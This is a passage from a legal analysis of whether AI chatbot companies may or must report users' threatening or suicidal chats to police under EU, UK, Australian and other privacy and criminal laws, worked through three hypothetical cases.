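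OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* accepts that the bill strengthens some rights but raises a related objection, that it ends the independent Privacy Commissioner's oversight of businesses. According to the lawyer's blog privacylawyer.ca (2026), a new commissioner inside the digital safety commission would take over. If both bills pass as written, the body that advises companies when to call the police would also decide whether they broke privacy law by doing so. Companies might get more consistent answers, but users would lose an outside regulator whose main job is to defend their privacy.

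The cabinet will choose when each part of Bill C-34 takes effect. Geist quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member of Parliament, telling the House that the government expected to need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and produce the first rules. If the review clause took effect at the start of 2028, the minister would have until 2031 to begin the review that must recommend for or against a duty to notify the police.

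## European Union law: grounds for sharing and a duty to report

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, including storing a chat, scanning it or sending it to the police. The GDPR has no emergency exception like those in the United States and Canada, so the company has to prove that at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 applied. If it can't, it can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

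Consent is one of the six grounds, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to give it. To justify a referral, the company will usually have to show that it was protecting a life, pursuing a "legitimate interest", or complying with a legal duty to report. The choice matters because the EU's highest court has questioned whether companies can rely on legitimate interests for this purpose, and because a separate EU law may require the company to report the chat anyway.

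### Protecting a life

Article 6(1)(d) lets a company use data when necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or another person. Recital 46, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, describes these as interests essential for someone's life. Recital 112 adds physical integrity, so a threat of serious injury probably qualifies. The article does not mention imminence or limit who may receive the data. A company could rely on this ground to call the police, the target in case A or the sister in case C, as long as it shares no more than it needs to.

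Under Recital 46, when the life in danger is not the user's own, the company should use this ground only if no other ground clearly applies. The article also does not specify what the company must believe. As in Canada, a company that mistakes a novelist's draft for a plan has no assurance that the regulator will judge it by what it knew at the time.

The leading case on this ground concerned advertising data rather than emergencies. Facebook had been collecting data about its users from other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected, and a German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) which of the GDPR's grounds, if any, could justify the practice. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that protecting lives could not, in principle, justify it. Recital 46 gives epidemics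 and natural disasters as examples of when this ground applies, and the court thought a commercial social network could not invoke the protection of its users' lives "absolutely and in a purely abstract and preventive manner".

That reasoning does not seem to apply to a single urgent referral. In case A, the danger is concrete because the user has named a victim and a date, and the company would share one person's messages for one purpose. Case B is closer to what the court rejected, because the reviewer can point to violent talk but not to a plan, and would struggle to show that sharing the chat is necessary to save anyone.

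The ruling is a bigger problem for the scanning that brings a chat to the reviewer. Checking every conversation for signs of danger is preventive almost by definition, so the company needs another legal ground for it. Legitimate interests are the obvious candidate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has accepted that they may support voluntary searches for illegal content, a position that respondents to a public consultation welcomed (EDPB, 2026). But much of what worries a reviewer, including suicidal messages, is not illegal to write.

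### Whether reporting crime is a company's own interest

Recital 50 seems well suited to referrals. Under it, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities "in individual cases", unless a duty of secrecy forbids the report.

The CJEU took a different view of one purpose the German court had listed, sharing information with police to prevent, detect and prosecute crime. It held that this could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private operator like Meta, because it is "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity". That purpose could justify the use of data only where a legal obligation made the use necessary. The judgment's list of relevant recitals skips recital 50, so the court may not have considered it.

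Protecting a life remains a valid ground for disclosing chats to police after the EU Court of Justice's ruling in Meta Platforms, because the court confirmed that a company needs only one valid ground. Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*, a law firm's commentary, goes too far in taking the ruling to mean that disclosures to police are lawful only under a legal obligation, since the court was discussing legitimate interests.

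It is less clear whether a company can still rely on legitimate interests for a single referral. The court's reason, that helping the police is not part of Meta's business, applies to a single chat too. But the court was asked about mass collection, it included the words "in principle", and its ruling should not lightly be read as overruling a recital it never discussed. An AI company could also argue that preventing the use of its product to plan a killing is part of its business. That is a good argument for scanning chats and banning the user, but a weaker one for calling the police, because the ban already ends the misuse of the product.

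A company could also try to avoid the ruling by relying on the intended victim's interests. Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of "a third party" as well as the company's own, and the victim plainly has an interest in staying alive. The court's objection was about the interests the company itself may pursue. But almost every crime has a victim, so accepting this argument in full would leave little of the ruling. A cautious company would rely on vital interests whenever a life is at stake and keep the legitimate-interest argument in reserve. The difference between the two grounds matters most for lesser harms, such as a plan to burn down an empty house.

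The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, which the board finalised on 10 November, set three conditions for using this ground. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. The company must have no less intrusive way to achieve it equally well. The user's rights must not outweigh it, which depends partly on what the user could reasonably expect. The company must assess and document all this before it acts. A reviewer cannot do that from scratch during an emergency, so the company would need a standing assessment for its referral programme, and the reviewer would check only how the individual chat fits it. The company must also have told users about the interest when it collected their data, normally in its privacy notice. Unlike PIPEDA, the GDPR does not require a separate written notice after each emergency disclosure.

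### Health data and the suicidal user

A suicidal message contains information about the writer's health, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Article 9(1), as quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), prohibits the use of data "concerning health" unless an exception applies. The company therefore needs both an exception and a ground under Article 6.

The emergency exception in Article 9(2)(c) covers vital interests, but only where the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. The user in case C is typing to a chatbot, so the company can ask them for permission to call someone. If they refuse, the exception as worded does not apply, even though protecting the same user's life is a valid ground under Article 6.

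A company could argue that someone in an acute suicidal crisis cannot make a real decision. That will sometimes be true, but many people who think about suicide can still make decisions, and a reviewer who has only the chat would struggle to tell which users can. The argument is much easier to make once a user writes that they have taken an overdose and then stops replying, but by then the company may have waited too long.

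The chatbot could ask the user for explicit consent, which is a separate exception. If the user agrees to let the company call their sister, the company can rely on that consent. If the user refuses, the company must choose between respecting the refusal, offering a crisis line, and disclosing the chat on a legal argument that may fail.

The incapacity condition is also a problem in case A, because Article 9 protects political opinions and religious beliefs too, and people who plan attacks often explain their motives. If the user's messages contain a manifesto, Article 9(2)(c) requires that the user be incapable of consenting, even when the life at stake is someone else's. Read literally, it would require a company to ask the user for consent before sending the police the motive along with the threat. Judges would be reluctant to reach that result. The company can reduce the risk by sending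 only the messages that describe the attack. In *Meta*, the CJEU held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole set of data under the ban if a company collects the items together and cannot separate them, but a reviewer choosing messages from a chat usually can separate them.

A better answer is Article 9(2)(g), which permits the use of sensitive data for a substantial public interest. It applies only if EU or national law provides for that use, with suitable safeguards. In Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU establishment, section 41 of the Data Protection Act 2018 may help. It lets companies use data, including sensitive data, for a new purpose where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or investigate crime. It is less clear that the section provides a complete legal ground, and it does not cover the user in case C, since suicide is not a crime in Ireland.

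### The duty to report threats to life

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online services, makes some disclosures mandatory. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are "likely to take place".

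The article requires only a suspicion, which is less than a belief, and it requires neither imminence nor an identified victim. It would easily cover the American committee's example of a terrorist plan with no date. "Safety" is broader than the American statute's "death or serious physical injury", but the threat must involve a crime, so the article does not cover a suicide that involves nobody else. It also does not authorise a call to the victim.

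The report goes to the member state concerned, which may be where the crime is likely to happen or where the suspect or the victim is. If the company cannot identify that state, it can inform the authorities where it is established, the EU's police agency Europol, or both. For OpenAI, the national authorities would be the Irish police. Germany's federal police, the BKA, run a portal for these reports, but a company has to register its staff's email addresses before using it, ideally before an emergency arises.

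The duty to report begins only when a company becomes aware of a possible threat. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor users and, according to recital 56, gives companies no legal basis for profiling them to find criminals. A company that looks for threats will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't. It is uncertain whether a classifier's alert counts as awareness before an employee has read the chat. An unread alert among thousands probably doesn't, but regulators and courts would have little sympathy for a company that let alerts accumulate to avoid learning of threats.

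The European Commission also acknowledges, in its questionnaire *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, that the article "remains open for interpretation in certain areas", including which national crimes it covers and what information a company must send. The consultation ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026). The national regulators' joint board has also adopted good practices with practical examples, according to the Commission's announcement, *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices*. Reviewers need examples most, but good practices cannot change the text or protect a company that misreads it.

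### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

Article 18 binds only hosting services, which the Act defines as services "consisting of the storage of information provided by, and at the request of" a user. There is disagreement over whether a chatbot fits this definition, and a similar disagreement over the definitions in the Stored Communications Act.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies as a host because users supply the prompts and implicitly ask for them to be stored by using a service that reopens and continues old conversations. It considers the case even clearer for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files and can share with others. It also cites an opposing argument from Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users request information from a chatbot but provide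 hardly any, because the model writes the text. Hacker's group also relied on an older CJEU ruling that a host can lose its special legal position if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' content.

For threats of violence, Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument. The threat is in what the user typed, so it does not matter much who wrote the reply. The older ruling was about when a host escapes liability for its users' content, not whether it stores that content. The European definition also lacks the American requirement that a company hold the data "solely" to serve the customer, so training on chats would not by itself take a company outside it. Their argument is weakest on the phrase "consisting of", because most people open ChatGPT to get an answer, not to store text. A user who chooses a temporary chat has even asked for it not to be stored long-term, though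 OpenAI still keeps such chats for 30 days.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation adds duties from January 2027, such as assessing the service's risks to public security and mental health. It does not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the Act does not expressly place search engines in hosting or either of its other two basic categories.

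The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. In Stan's account, the Commission did not call ChatGPT a platform because that would have suggested that its output is other people's content, for which platforms have some protection from liability. The same worry might make the Commission reluctant to call ChatGPT a host, but it could avoid the problem by treating OpenAI as a host of the prompts and not of the replies.

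It would be odd to make the duty depend on the search function. ChatGPT searches the web automatically for some prompts, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of them. Whether Article 18 covers the threat in case A might then depend on whether ChatGPT happened to run a search. The company's size should not matter either, because Article 18 applies to every hosting service, not just the very large ones. If storing prompts is enough, the duty binds Anthropic and small chatbot companies as well as OpenAI.

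### How the duty changes the privacy question

If Article 18 applies, the company has a ground under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. The court left this possibility open in *Meta*, provided that the obligation comes from EU or national law, serves the public interest and is proportionate. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that another article of the Digital Services Act, on protecting children, can provide this ground, and there is no obvious reason to treat Article 18 differently.

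Privacy law still applies when a company has a duty to report. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that the Digital Services Act applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, so the GDPR remains the framework for weighing that duty against privacy. A law that limits privacy must also have foreseeable effects. A user could object that Article 18 fails this test if even the Commission is unsure which crimes it covers, although a threat to kill must be among them.

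In case A, a hosting service must report the user to the police, and it can probably rely on Article 9(2)(g) to share any political or religious remarks that the police need. It may also warn the target to protect the target's life, but Article 18 does not cover that warning, which should reveal as little about the user as possible. If a chatbot is not a hosting service, the company may still report the threat on the ground of vital interests, but the Act does not require it to.

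Case B depends on whether days of messages about gun violence make a crime "likely". If the reviewer suspects that the user will shoot someone, a hosting service must report it. If the reviewer finds the messages merely disturbing, the company has no duty to report them and probably may not share them voluntarily, because the vital interests ground requires a real danger and the court has left almost no room to rely on legitimate interests. American law lets the company choose whether to report in a wide range of cases, but that range looks narrow in the EU.

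The penalties favour reporting. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, compared with 4% under the GDPR. A company that reported on a weak suspicion can also cite the low threshold in Article 18 in its defence. But it has no safe harbour, and a privacy regulator could still find that it shared too much data.

### Duties in Germany and France

Some member states also impose reporting duties under criminal law. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who credibly learns that somebody is planning one of a list of serious crimes, including murder, and does not report it while it can still be prevented. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person can satisfy the duty by telling either the authorities or the intended victim, so the warning call in case A would satisfy it, although Article 18 does not cover such a call. The duty falls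 on individuals, which could include the reviewer who read the chat. Case B would not trigger it because there is no planned crime to report. It is unclear how far either the German duty or the French rule applies to a reviewer in Dublin or San Francisco.

France's duty is broader. Article 223-6 of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, either directly or by calling for help, when they could do so without risk to themselves or others. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, and French prosecutors can charge companies as well as people. The danger need not come from a crime, so the article can cover a user who is about to commit suicide. Section 323c of Germany's Criminal Code also imposes a general duty to rescue, and German courts have treated a suicide attempt as an emergency that can trigger it.

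For a suicidal user in France, the company could therefore argue that it had a legal obligation to act, which neither Article 18 nor Germany's section 138 provides in case C. It could also try to rely on that obligation as the national law required by Article 9(2)(g), although a general criminal provision contains few of the safeguards the GDPR requires. To meet the French duty to get help, the company would usually need to share only an address and a sentence about the danger, not the conversation, though that sentence is still health data.

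## The United Kingdom and Australia: two attempts at clearer wording

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept the GDPR in domestic law as the "UK GDPR". A company that relied on legitimate interests to share a chat still had to weigh its reasons against the user's rights. JUSTICE's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), a briefing by a British law reform group, notes that organisations responding to a 2021 government consultation lacked confidence in doing this. In 2025 Parliament removed this requirement for a short list of purposes, including preventing crime. Australia also wanted organisations to share sooner. Its main change was to remove the word "imminent" from its exception for threats to life, first for businesses in general and nine years later for phone companies.

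### Britain's approved purposes

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a new ground to the UK GDPR, "recognised legitimate interests", which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may use it when a disclosure is necessary for one of five purposes. Three of these, which cover emergencies, crime and the safeguarding of vulnerable people, fit dangerous chats most closely. The other two are protecting national or public security and answering a public body that needs the data for its official work. In a House of Lords debate (Camrose, 2024), the minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch said the government wanted to give organisations "greater confidence" and to avoid delays in sharing.

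The emergency purpose is probably the least useful, although it sounds the most suitable. The Act takes its definition of an emergency from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers wars, terrorism and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, has published guidance on each purpose. The ICO's *Emergencies condition* gives extreme weather, pandemics and cyber-attacks on infrastructure as typical examples, and excludes a customer who falls seriously ill on a company's premises. The definition presumably also excludes a suicide attempt or a threat to kill one person, but it might cover a plan to bomb a railway station. The guidance also expects the event to cause harm "imminently". The regulator's reading thus brings back a requirement that the US Congress, Quebec and Australia all removed.

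The crime purpose is much broader. It covers any disclosure necessary for "detecting, investigating or preventing crime" or for catching offenders. It sets no minimum for the seriousness of the crime, no time limit and no restriction on who may receive the data, and it doesn't require an identified victim. It would cover a threat to burn down an empty house, which the American exception may not. The Act also makes preventing crime a private company's own legitimate interest in the UK, removing the doubt that the EU's highest court created when it held that, in principle, it was not.

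Companies may use the crime purpose before the police ask for anything. The ICO's *Crime condition* gives the example of a shop owner whose camera films a customer hiding expensive goods in a coat. The owner obscures the other people in the footage and sends it to the police. An AI company could similarly send the threatening messages and leave out what the user wrote about friends and colleagues. The example helps a company decide how much to send but not whether to send it, because the shop owner has film of the theft, while a reviewer has only words and has to guess what the user will do.

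For safeguarding, everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts only if the company has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are suffering or at risk of harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. The harm may be physical, mental or emotional. ICO's *Safeguarding condition* advises companies to take "an objective and reasonable view" and does not expect them to have confirmation. The vulnerable person need not be the user, so a company could rely on this purpose when an adult describes hurting a child. When a user is suicidal, a chatbot company may not know whether they are under 18 or must meet the test for adults.

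### What goes and what stays

The new ground still requires a disclosure to be necessary, but the company no longer has to weigh its purpose against the user's rights. The ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?* explains that this is because "the law has already done so".

The change matters little in case A, where almost anyone would put the target's life above the user's privacy. It matters more when the balance is close, as it may be for the user in case B. The company no longer has to consider how a police visit might affect a harmless teenager, but it must still decide whether the disclosure is necessary.

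The disclosure must still be necessary. The ICO expects it to be targeted and proportionate, and a company fails the test if a reasonable, less intrusive step would achieve the same thing. Sending the police a year of chats when three messages would be enough is hard to defend. The company should also record why the ground applies. Users keep the right to object to the use of their data, but it is of little use to someone who first learns of a referral when the police arrive.

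The Act does not clearly protect honest mistakes. When a company discloses a chat to safeguard an adult, the legal test depends partly on what the company had cause to suspect, but the provision on crime has no similar wording. If a reviewer mistakes a novelist's draft for a murder plan, the company has to argue that the disclosure was necessary to prevent a crime, even though no one was planning one. The American good-faith test gives companies firmer protection when they make such mistakes.

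According to the ICO's *When can we use recognised legitimate interest?*, the new ground does not cover significant decisions about a person made solely by automated processing. Sending someone's chats to the police is surely significant, so a company that let a classifier do it without human review would need another ground.

Sharing sensitive data, such as information about health, politics or religion, still needs a separate justification under Article 9. The new ground has no equivalent there, but the Data Protection Act 2018 covers many of these cases. It lets a company share sensitive data if this is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act, asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and there is a substantial public interest. A company that gives such data to the police does not need the policy document that the Act usually requires. It can therefore send British police a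 would-be attacker's manifesto along with the threat, on a clearer legal basis than the GDPR alone provides.

Suicide is not a crime in the UK, so this route does not help in case C. A separate rule in the 2018 Act covers the safeguarding of children and adults at risk. During the Lords debate, Lord Scriven proposed excluding health data from the new ground. Jones replied that organisations could then not use the ground to report safeguarding concerns related to a vulnerable person's health. Her answer is persuasive, because a report that a user is suicidal almost inevitably mentions the user's health.

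### The regulator's advice on urgent sharing

The ICO's general advice, *Data sharing in an urgent situation or in an emergency*, is plainer than the statute. It tells organisations to "go ahead and share data as is necessary and proportionate". It treats the need to prevent serious physical harm to one person as an emergency, and mentions individual instances of self-harm among events where fast sharing can matter. It says organisations should consider the risks of both sharing and not sharing, and may write up their reasons afterwards.

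This advice uses "emergency" in its everyday sense, while the guidance on the new ground uses the narrow statutory sense. A reviewer could learn from one page that a suicide attempt is an emergency and from another that it probably isn't. The two pages are consistent, because a company can share the chat to protect the user's vital interests without using the emergency purpose. But a reviewer has to know both pages to see this, which is a poor result for a reform meant to make sharing simpler.

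The ICO has also tried to reassure people who fear a penalty. Its guide for universities and colleges, *Sharing personal data in an emergency*, acknowledges that some hesitate to share students' data in an emergency, citing data protection. It says the ICO "does not seek to penalise" organisations that act in good faith and in the public interest. The Independent reported that John Edwards, as Information Commissioner, told people working with children that they would "not get in trouble with the ICO" for trying to prevent serious harm to a child. The ICO gave employers similar advice in *Information Sharing in Mental Health Emergencies at Work* (2024).

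These assurances resemble the American good-faith rule, but they are only enforcement policy and do not stop a user from suing for compensation. The ICO wrote them for universities, employers and people who work with children, who usually know the person involved. An AI company that has never met the user might get the same leniency, but it would be relying on an analogy.

### The case against the British reform

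Defend Digital Me's *Data Use and Access Bill, House of Commons Committee Stage (2025)* (2025) argues that the reform solves the wrong problem. The group, which campaigns for children's privacy, points out that the vital interests ground already let organisations act when someone urgently needed help. It blames any barriers on "poor understanding, poor training, and poor practice". The ICO's account supports this, because it describes universities hesitating over disclosures that the law already allowed.

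The government's best reply is that the new ground covers situations that vital interests do not, including lesser crimes and emotional harm to a child. That is true, but it means the reform expands what companies may share as well as clarifying it. Defend Digital Me wrongly warned that the reform would remove the right to object. The ICO's guidance confirms that people still have that right.

JUSTICE argues that if companies must still consider people's rights when they decide what is necessary, the reform will save little time and may confuse them, and that if they need not, nobody will consider the individual at all. Its example is a shop owner who fights crime by livestreaming cameras that overlook a school playground. Under the ICO's guidance, the owner would probably fail the necessity test, since there are less intrusive ways to deter thieves. That weakens the example but supports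 JUSTICE's first point, because companies must still do much of the old weighing when they decide what is "necessary".

Open Rights Group (2024), a digital-rights organisation, objects that companies sharing people's data for purposes such as detecting crime no longer have to consider what those people legitimately expect to happen to it. This is a substantial loss for chatbot users, because their expectation that a conversation will stay private is one of the main reasons for a company not to disclose it in a doubtful case.

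Critics also dislike the power to add purposes to the list by regulation, without a new Act. Jones told the Lords that any addition would have to serve an important public interest, and that the government would first have to consult the ICO and consider the effect on people's rights. Defend Digital Me quotes her as saying in March 2024, when she was in opposition, that she saw "no strong reason for needing that extra power".

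There is little evidence yet of the reform's effects. ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026), the final guidance, came out on 23 March 2026, more than six weeks after the ground took effect. ICO's *Consultation on our draft recognised legitimate interest guidance* reports that most respondents, especially those from larger organisations, felt confident about using the ground after reading the draft. Safeguarding was the most common purpose for which respondents had already been handling data, closely followed by crime. These answers come only from organisations that chose to respond, and they don't show that anyone now shares data sooner.

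### Australia's "serious threat"

Section 16A of Australia's Privacy Act lists "permitted general situations" in which an organisation may share personal information. In the text published by AustLII, a legal database, one such situation is when the organisation reasonably believes it has to share the information to reduce or prevent a "serious threat". The threat may be to public health or safety, or to the life, health or safety of "any individual". *Chapter C permitted general situations*, guidance from the Australian privacy regulator (OAIC), explains that it must also be "unreasonable or impracticable" to get consent from the person the information is about.

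Section 16A covers in one provision most of what the British rules cover in several. It applies to chats, health information and account records, and it does not restrict who may receive them. Because the test is reasonable belief, a careful reviewer who turns out to be wrong has still followed the law. Unlike Canada's emergency clause, section 16A does not require the company to write to the user.

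The earlier rule for businesses required a threat to an individual to be both "serious and imminent". In its 2008 report on privacy, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government, recommended removing "imminent". It thought requiring both was too strict because this could prevent an organisation from acting until a threat had nearly become a crisis. Parliament adopted the change in 2012, and it took effect in March 2014. The condition about consent was added at the same time.

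Critics could object that, without the word "imminent", a company could act on a vague worry about the distant future. The ALRC answered that seriousness depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. New Zealand's privacy statute says this explicitly, listing the likelihood, severity and timing of the harm as the factors that determine whether a threat is serious. *What's a 'serious threat'?*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, explains that not all three have to be present. A company there can therefore treat a distant date as a reason for caution without treating it as a bar to disclosure. Section 16A leaves Australian companies to work this out for themselves.

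### Missing people and phone companies

Australia's telecommunications law kept the word "imminent" after the 2014 change. The Telecommunications Act 1997 separately forbids phone companies to disclose customer information, and section 287 made an exception only for a "serious and imminent threat to the life or health of a person". The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 41, 2022–23* describes this limit as a long-standing and well-known problem for police looking for missing people. Police often want a phone company to "triangulate" a phone, or estimate its position from nearby mobile towers.

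Police could often show that a missing person was in serious danger, but not that the danger was imminent. Someone who has left home in distress may be about to die or may be asleep in a motel, and the police could often find out which from the phone's location. The old test therefore required them to already have the kind of knowledge they were trying to obtain.

Two inquests in New South Wales brought the problem to the government's attention. InnovationAus' *Govt to expand telco data access for police to find missing people* reports that the state coroner, Teresa O'Sullivan, criticised the test as an "unrealistic bar" in the 2020 inquest into the death of Thomas Hunt. In October 2022, after another inquest, the deputy state coroner wrote to the communications minister urging that the word "imminent" be repealed. ARN's *Imminent dropped from Telco Act bill passes Senate* reports that police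 had asked for triangulation in both cases and were refused because there was no "imminent threat".

The official explanation of the bill, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces, is less definite about who was at fault. It describes police agencies struggling to form a reasonable belief that a threat was imminent, and calls the word "imminent" "a barrier to progressing a triangulation request". That could mean that a phone company refused, or that the police never made a formal request. It also says only that triangulation "may have helped" to locate the two people. The findings of the second inquest were not public, so outsiders could not check that case.

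Parliament removed "imminent" in March 2023, five months after the letter. Michelle Rowland, the Minister for Communications, had argued in *Amendments telecommunications legislation will help find missing people* that it "can often be impossible to show imminence". *Life-saving changes for telecommunications legislation*, a summary by the responsible government department (DITRDCA), makes clear that disclosure remains voluntary. A phone company may still refuse if it doubts that the threat is serious.

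The main new safeguard is a requirement that phone companies keep more detailed records of the disclosures they make, under rules that the government developed in consultation with the privacy regulator (Minister for Communications, *Changes telecommunications legislation will help save lives*). The department (DITRDCA) later published its *Policy Statement of Intent under Section 287 of the Telecommunications Act 1997* (2024), which gives police and emergency services guidance on how to make requests but is not legal advice.

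The change carries a risk for adults who go missing on purpose. A woman who has fled a violent partner may not want anyone to find her, and the partner may be the person who reports her missing. The law no longer requires imminent danger before her phone company gives the police her location. The police can confirm that she is safe without revealing where she is, but she depends on their judgement. A Senate committee that examined the bill concluded that it struck an appropriate balance between privacy and public safety.

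Nobody appears to have measured whether police now find missing people sooner. The new records should show how many disclosures phone companies make, but not how many requests they refuse or how many disclosures led police to someone in time. The case for the amendment rests mainly on the two inquests and on how hard it was to defend the logic of the old test.

### The three cases

In case A, a company can report the user in either country. In the UK, it can rely on the crime purpose to inform the police and, if necessary to prevent the attack, to warn the target. In Australia, the threat is plainly serious, and asking the user for consent would be unreasonable because it would alert them, so section 16A allows the company to report the user and call the target.

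Case B is harder, and the reviewer must answer a different question under each law. A British company must show that telling the police is necessary to prevent a crime. The ICO's guidance requires a disclosure to be "more than just useful", so a referral made just in case will probably fail that test. If the user is under 18, the company can rely on safeguarding instead and contact a parent or the local child protection team. An Australian company must reasonably believe that there is a serious threat. The lack of a specific date or victim does not matter, because a threat to public safety is enough. But several days of messages about guns may not support that belief without further evidence, such as access to a weapon.

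In case C, a British company can share the chat to protect the user's life, but it also needs a justification for sharing health data. If the user is capable of consenting and refuses, the emergency exception in Article 9 does not apply. The company would then have to treat the user as an adult at risk. That may work if the user has severe depression and cannot keep themselves safe, but it is less likely to work if the user has just gone bankrupt and has no history of illness. Sharing is much easier to justify when a suicidal user is under 18, because minors automatically count as vulnerable.

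Australian law covers the user in case C as "any individual", so the company may contact the police, a doctor or the sister. The difficulty is consent, because the user is typing and the company could ask for it. If the user refuses, the company's better argument is that it is unreasonable to make someone's life depend on an answer given during a crisis. It might also argue that consent has become impracticable to obtain, but then a refusal would never count.

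Section 287 could matter in case C even though it does not apply to an AI company that provides no phone or internet service. The AI company may know only the user's email address and the approximate location of their internet connection. It could give the police the suicidal messages under section 16A, and the police could then ask the user's phone company for the phone's location under section 287. Before 2023, the phone company might have refused if the user planned to die by suicide on a date several weeks away.

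### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets a business share personal data without consent to protect someone's life, body or property if consent is difficult to obtain. The Act does not mention imminence, but South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires the disclosure to be clearly necessary to protect the life, body or property of the user or someone else from imminent danger. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is phasing in, allows the use of data to respond to a "medical emergency" that threatens anyone's life or immediately threatens their health. That wording fits case C better than case A, but a separate section lifts most of the Act's restrictions when a company uses data to prevent or investigate an offence.

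## Foreign police and false emergency requests

The privacy laws of Canada, Britain and Australia all let a company send a threatening chat to the local police. But an American company with users there must also obey American law, and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act does not appear to cover foreign police. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI serves users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) through an Irish company and most others through an American one, so a user in Vancouver is presumably a customer of the American company. The user's nationality does not matter, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011) that American law also protects foreigners' messages stored in the United States.

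### Whether the exception covers foreign police

The exception lets a company send content only to a "governmental entity", which section 2711(4) of the U.S. Code limits to American federal, state and local bodies. That excludes the RCMP, Canada's national police force. When Congress added a clause on disclosures abroad in 2018, it used the phrase "a foreign government", which suggests that it did not think "governmental entity" included foreign governments.

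The US government has told other countries the opposite. In 2016 a Council of Europe committee asked governments whether companies on their territory could give data to foreign police in an emergency without a formal request between governments. *Emergency requests for the immediate disclosure of data stored in another jurisdiction* (2016) collects replies from 33 countries, and only the United States answered with a plain yes. It replied that a company with a good-faith belief in a threat to life could disclose "all types of data", and that foreign police should try this route before a formal request. The US did not explain in its reply how this fits the definition.

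The law firm ZwillGen's guide *Responding to Foreign Requests for Data Through the MLAT Process* (2017) explains that the text of the Act authorises emergency disclosure of content only to American law enforcement, but adds that companies have made such disclosures to foreign governments anyway, relying partly on their own terms of service. Apple requires foreign requests for content to comply with American privacy law "with the exception of emergency circumstances". OpenAI's emergency policy covers "law enforcement agencies or government agencies" without limiting them to American ones, but OpenAI promises to evaluate each request "in compliance with applicable law". Van Dort considers the policy consistent with the Act. That is right for American police, but for foreign police it depends on how OpenAI applies the phrase "in compliance with applicable law".

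Terms of service might allow disclosure to foreign police because the Act's consent exception does not restrict who receives the content. According to *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's policy allows disclosure to government authorities, law enforcement "or other third parties" to prevent serious harm. That wording is broad enough to cover the RCMP, but a judge would have to accept a privacy policy as the user's consent.

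A company that called the RCMP directly in case A would probably face few consequences. The user would have to sue, and the company could cite the government's 2016 answer as evidence of its good faith. But a lawyer with an hour to advise the company would find that the statute's text weighs against disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) reports that many American companies refused to give data directly to foreign investigators even when served with an order, partly because they feared liability at home.

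### Going through the FBI

The company can avoid this problem by sending the chat to the FBI. The exception covers danger to "any person", including someone in Canada, and the Act does not restrict what the FBI does with the chat afterwards. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI's information reached the authorities through the FBI.

Foreign police can use the same channel for emergency requests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Obtaining Electronic Evidence from the United States* (2016), a set of slides for foreign investigators, advises them to contact the FBI's legal attaché for their country. The advice covers terrorism cases and others involving "imminent danger of death or serious injury", although Congress had removed the similar word "immediate" from the statute years earlier.

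The formal alternative is a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take many months. American officials told the Council of Europe that they speed up such requests in an emergency. But the police can get an account's content only after a US judge finds probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime. A treaty request is therefore of little use for finding a suicidal user whom nobody suspects of a crime.

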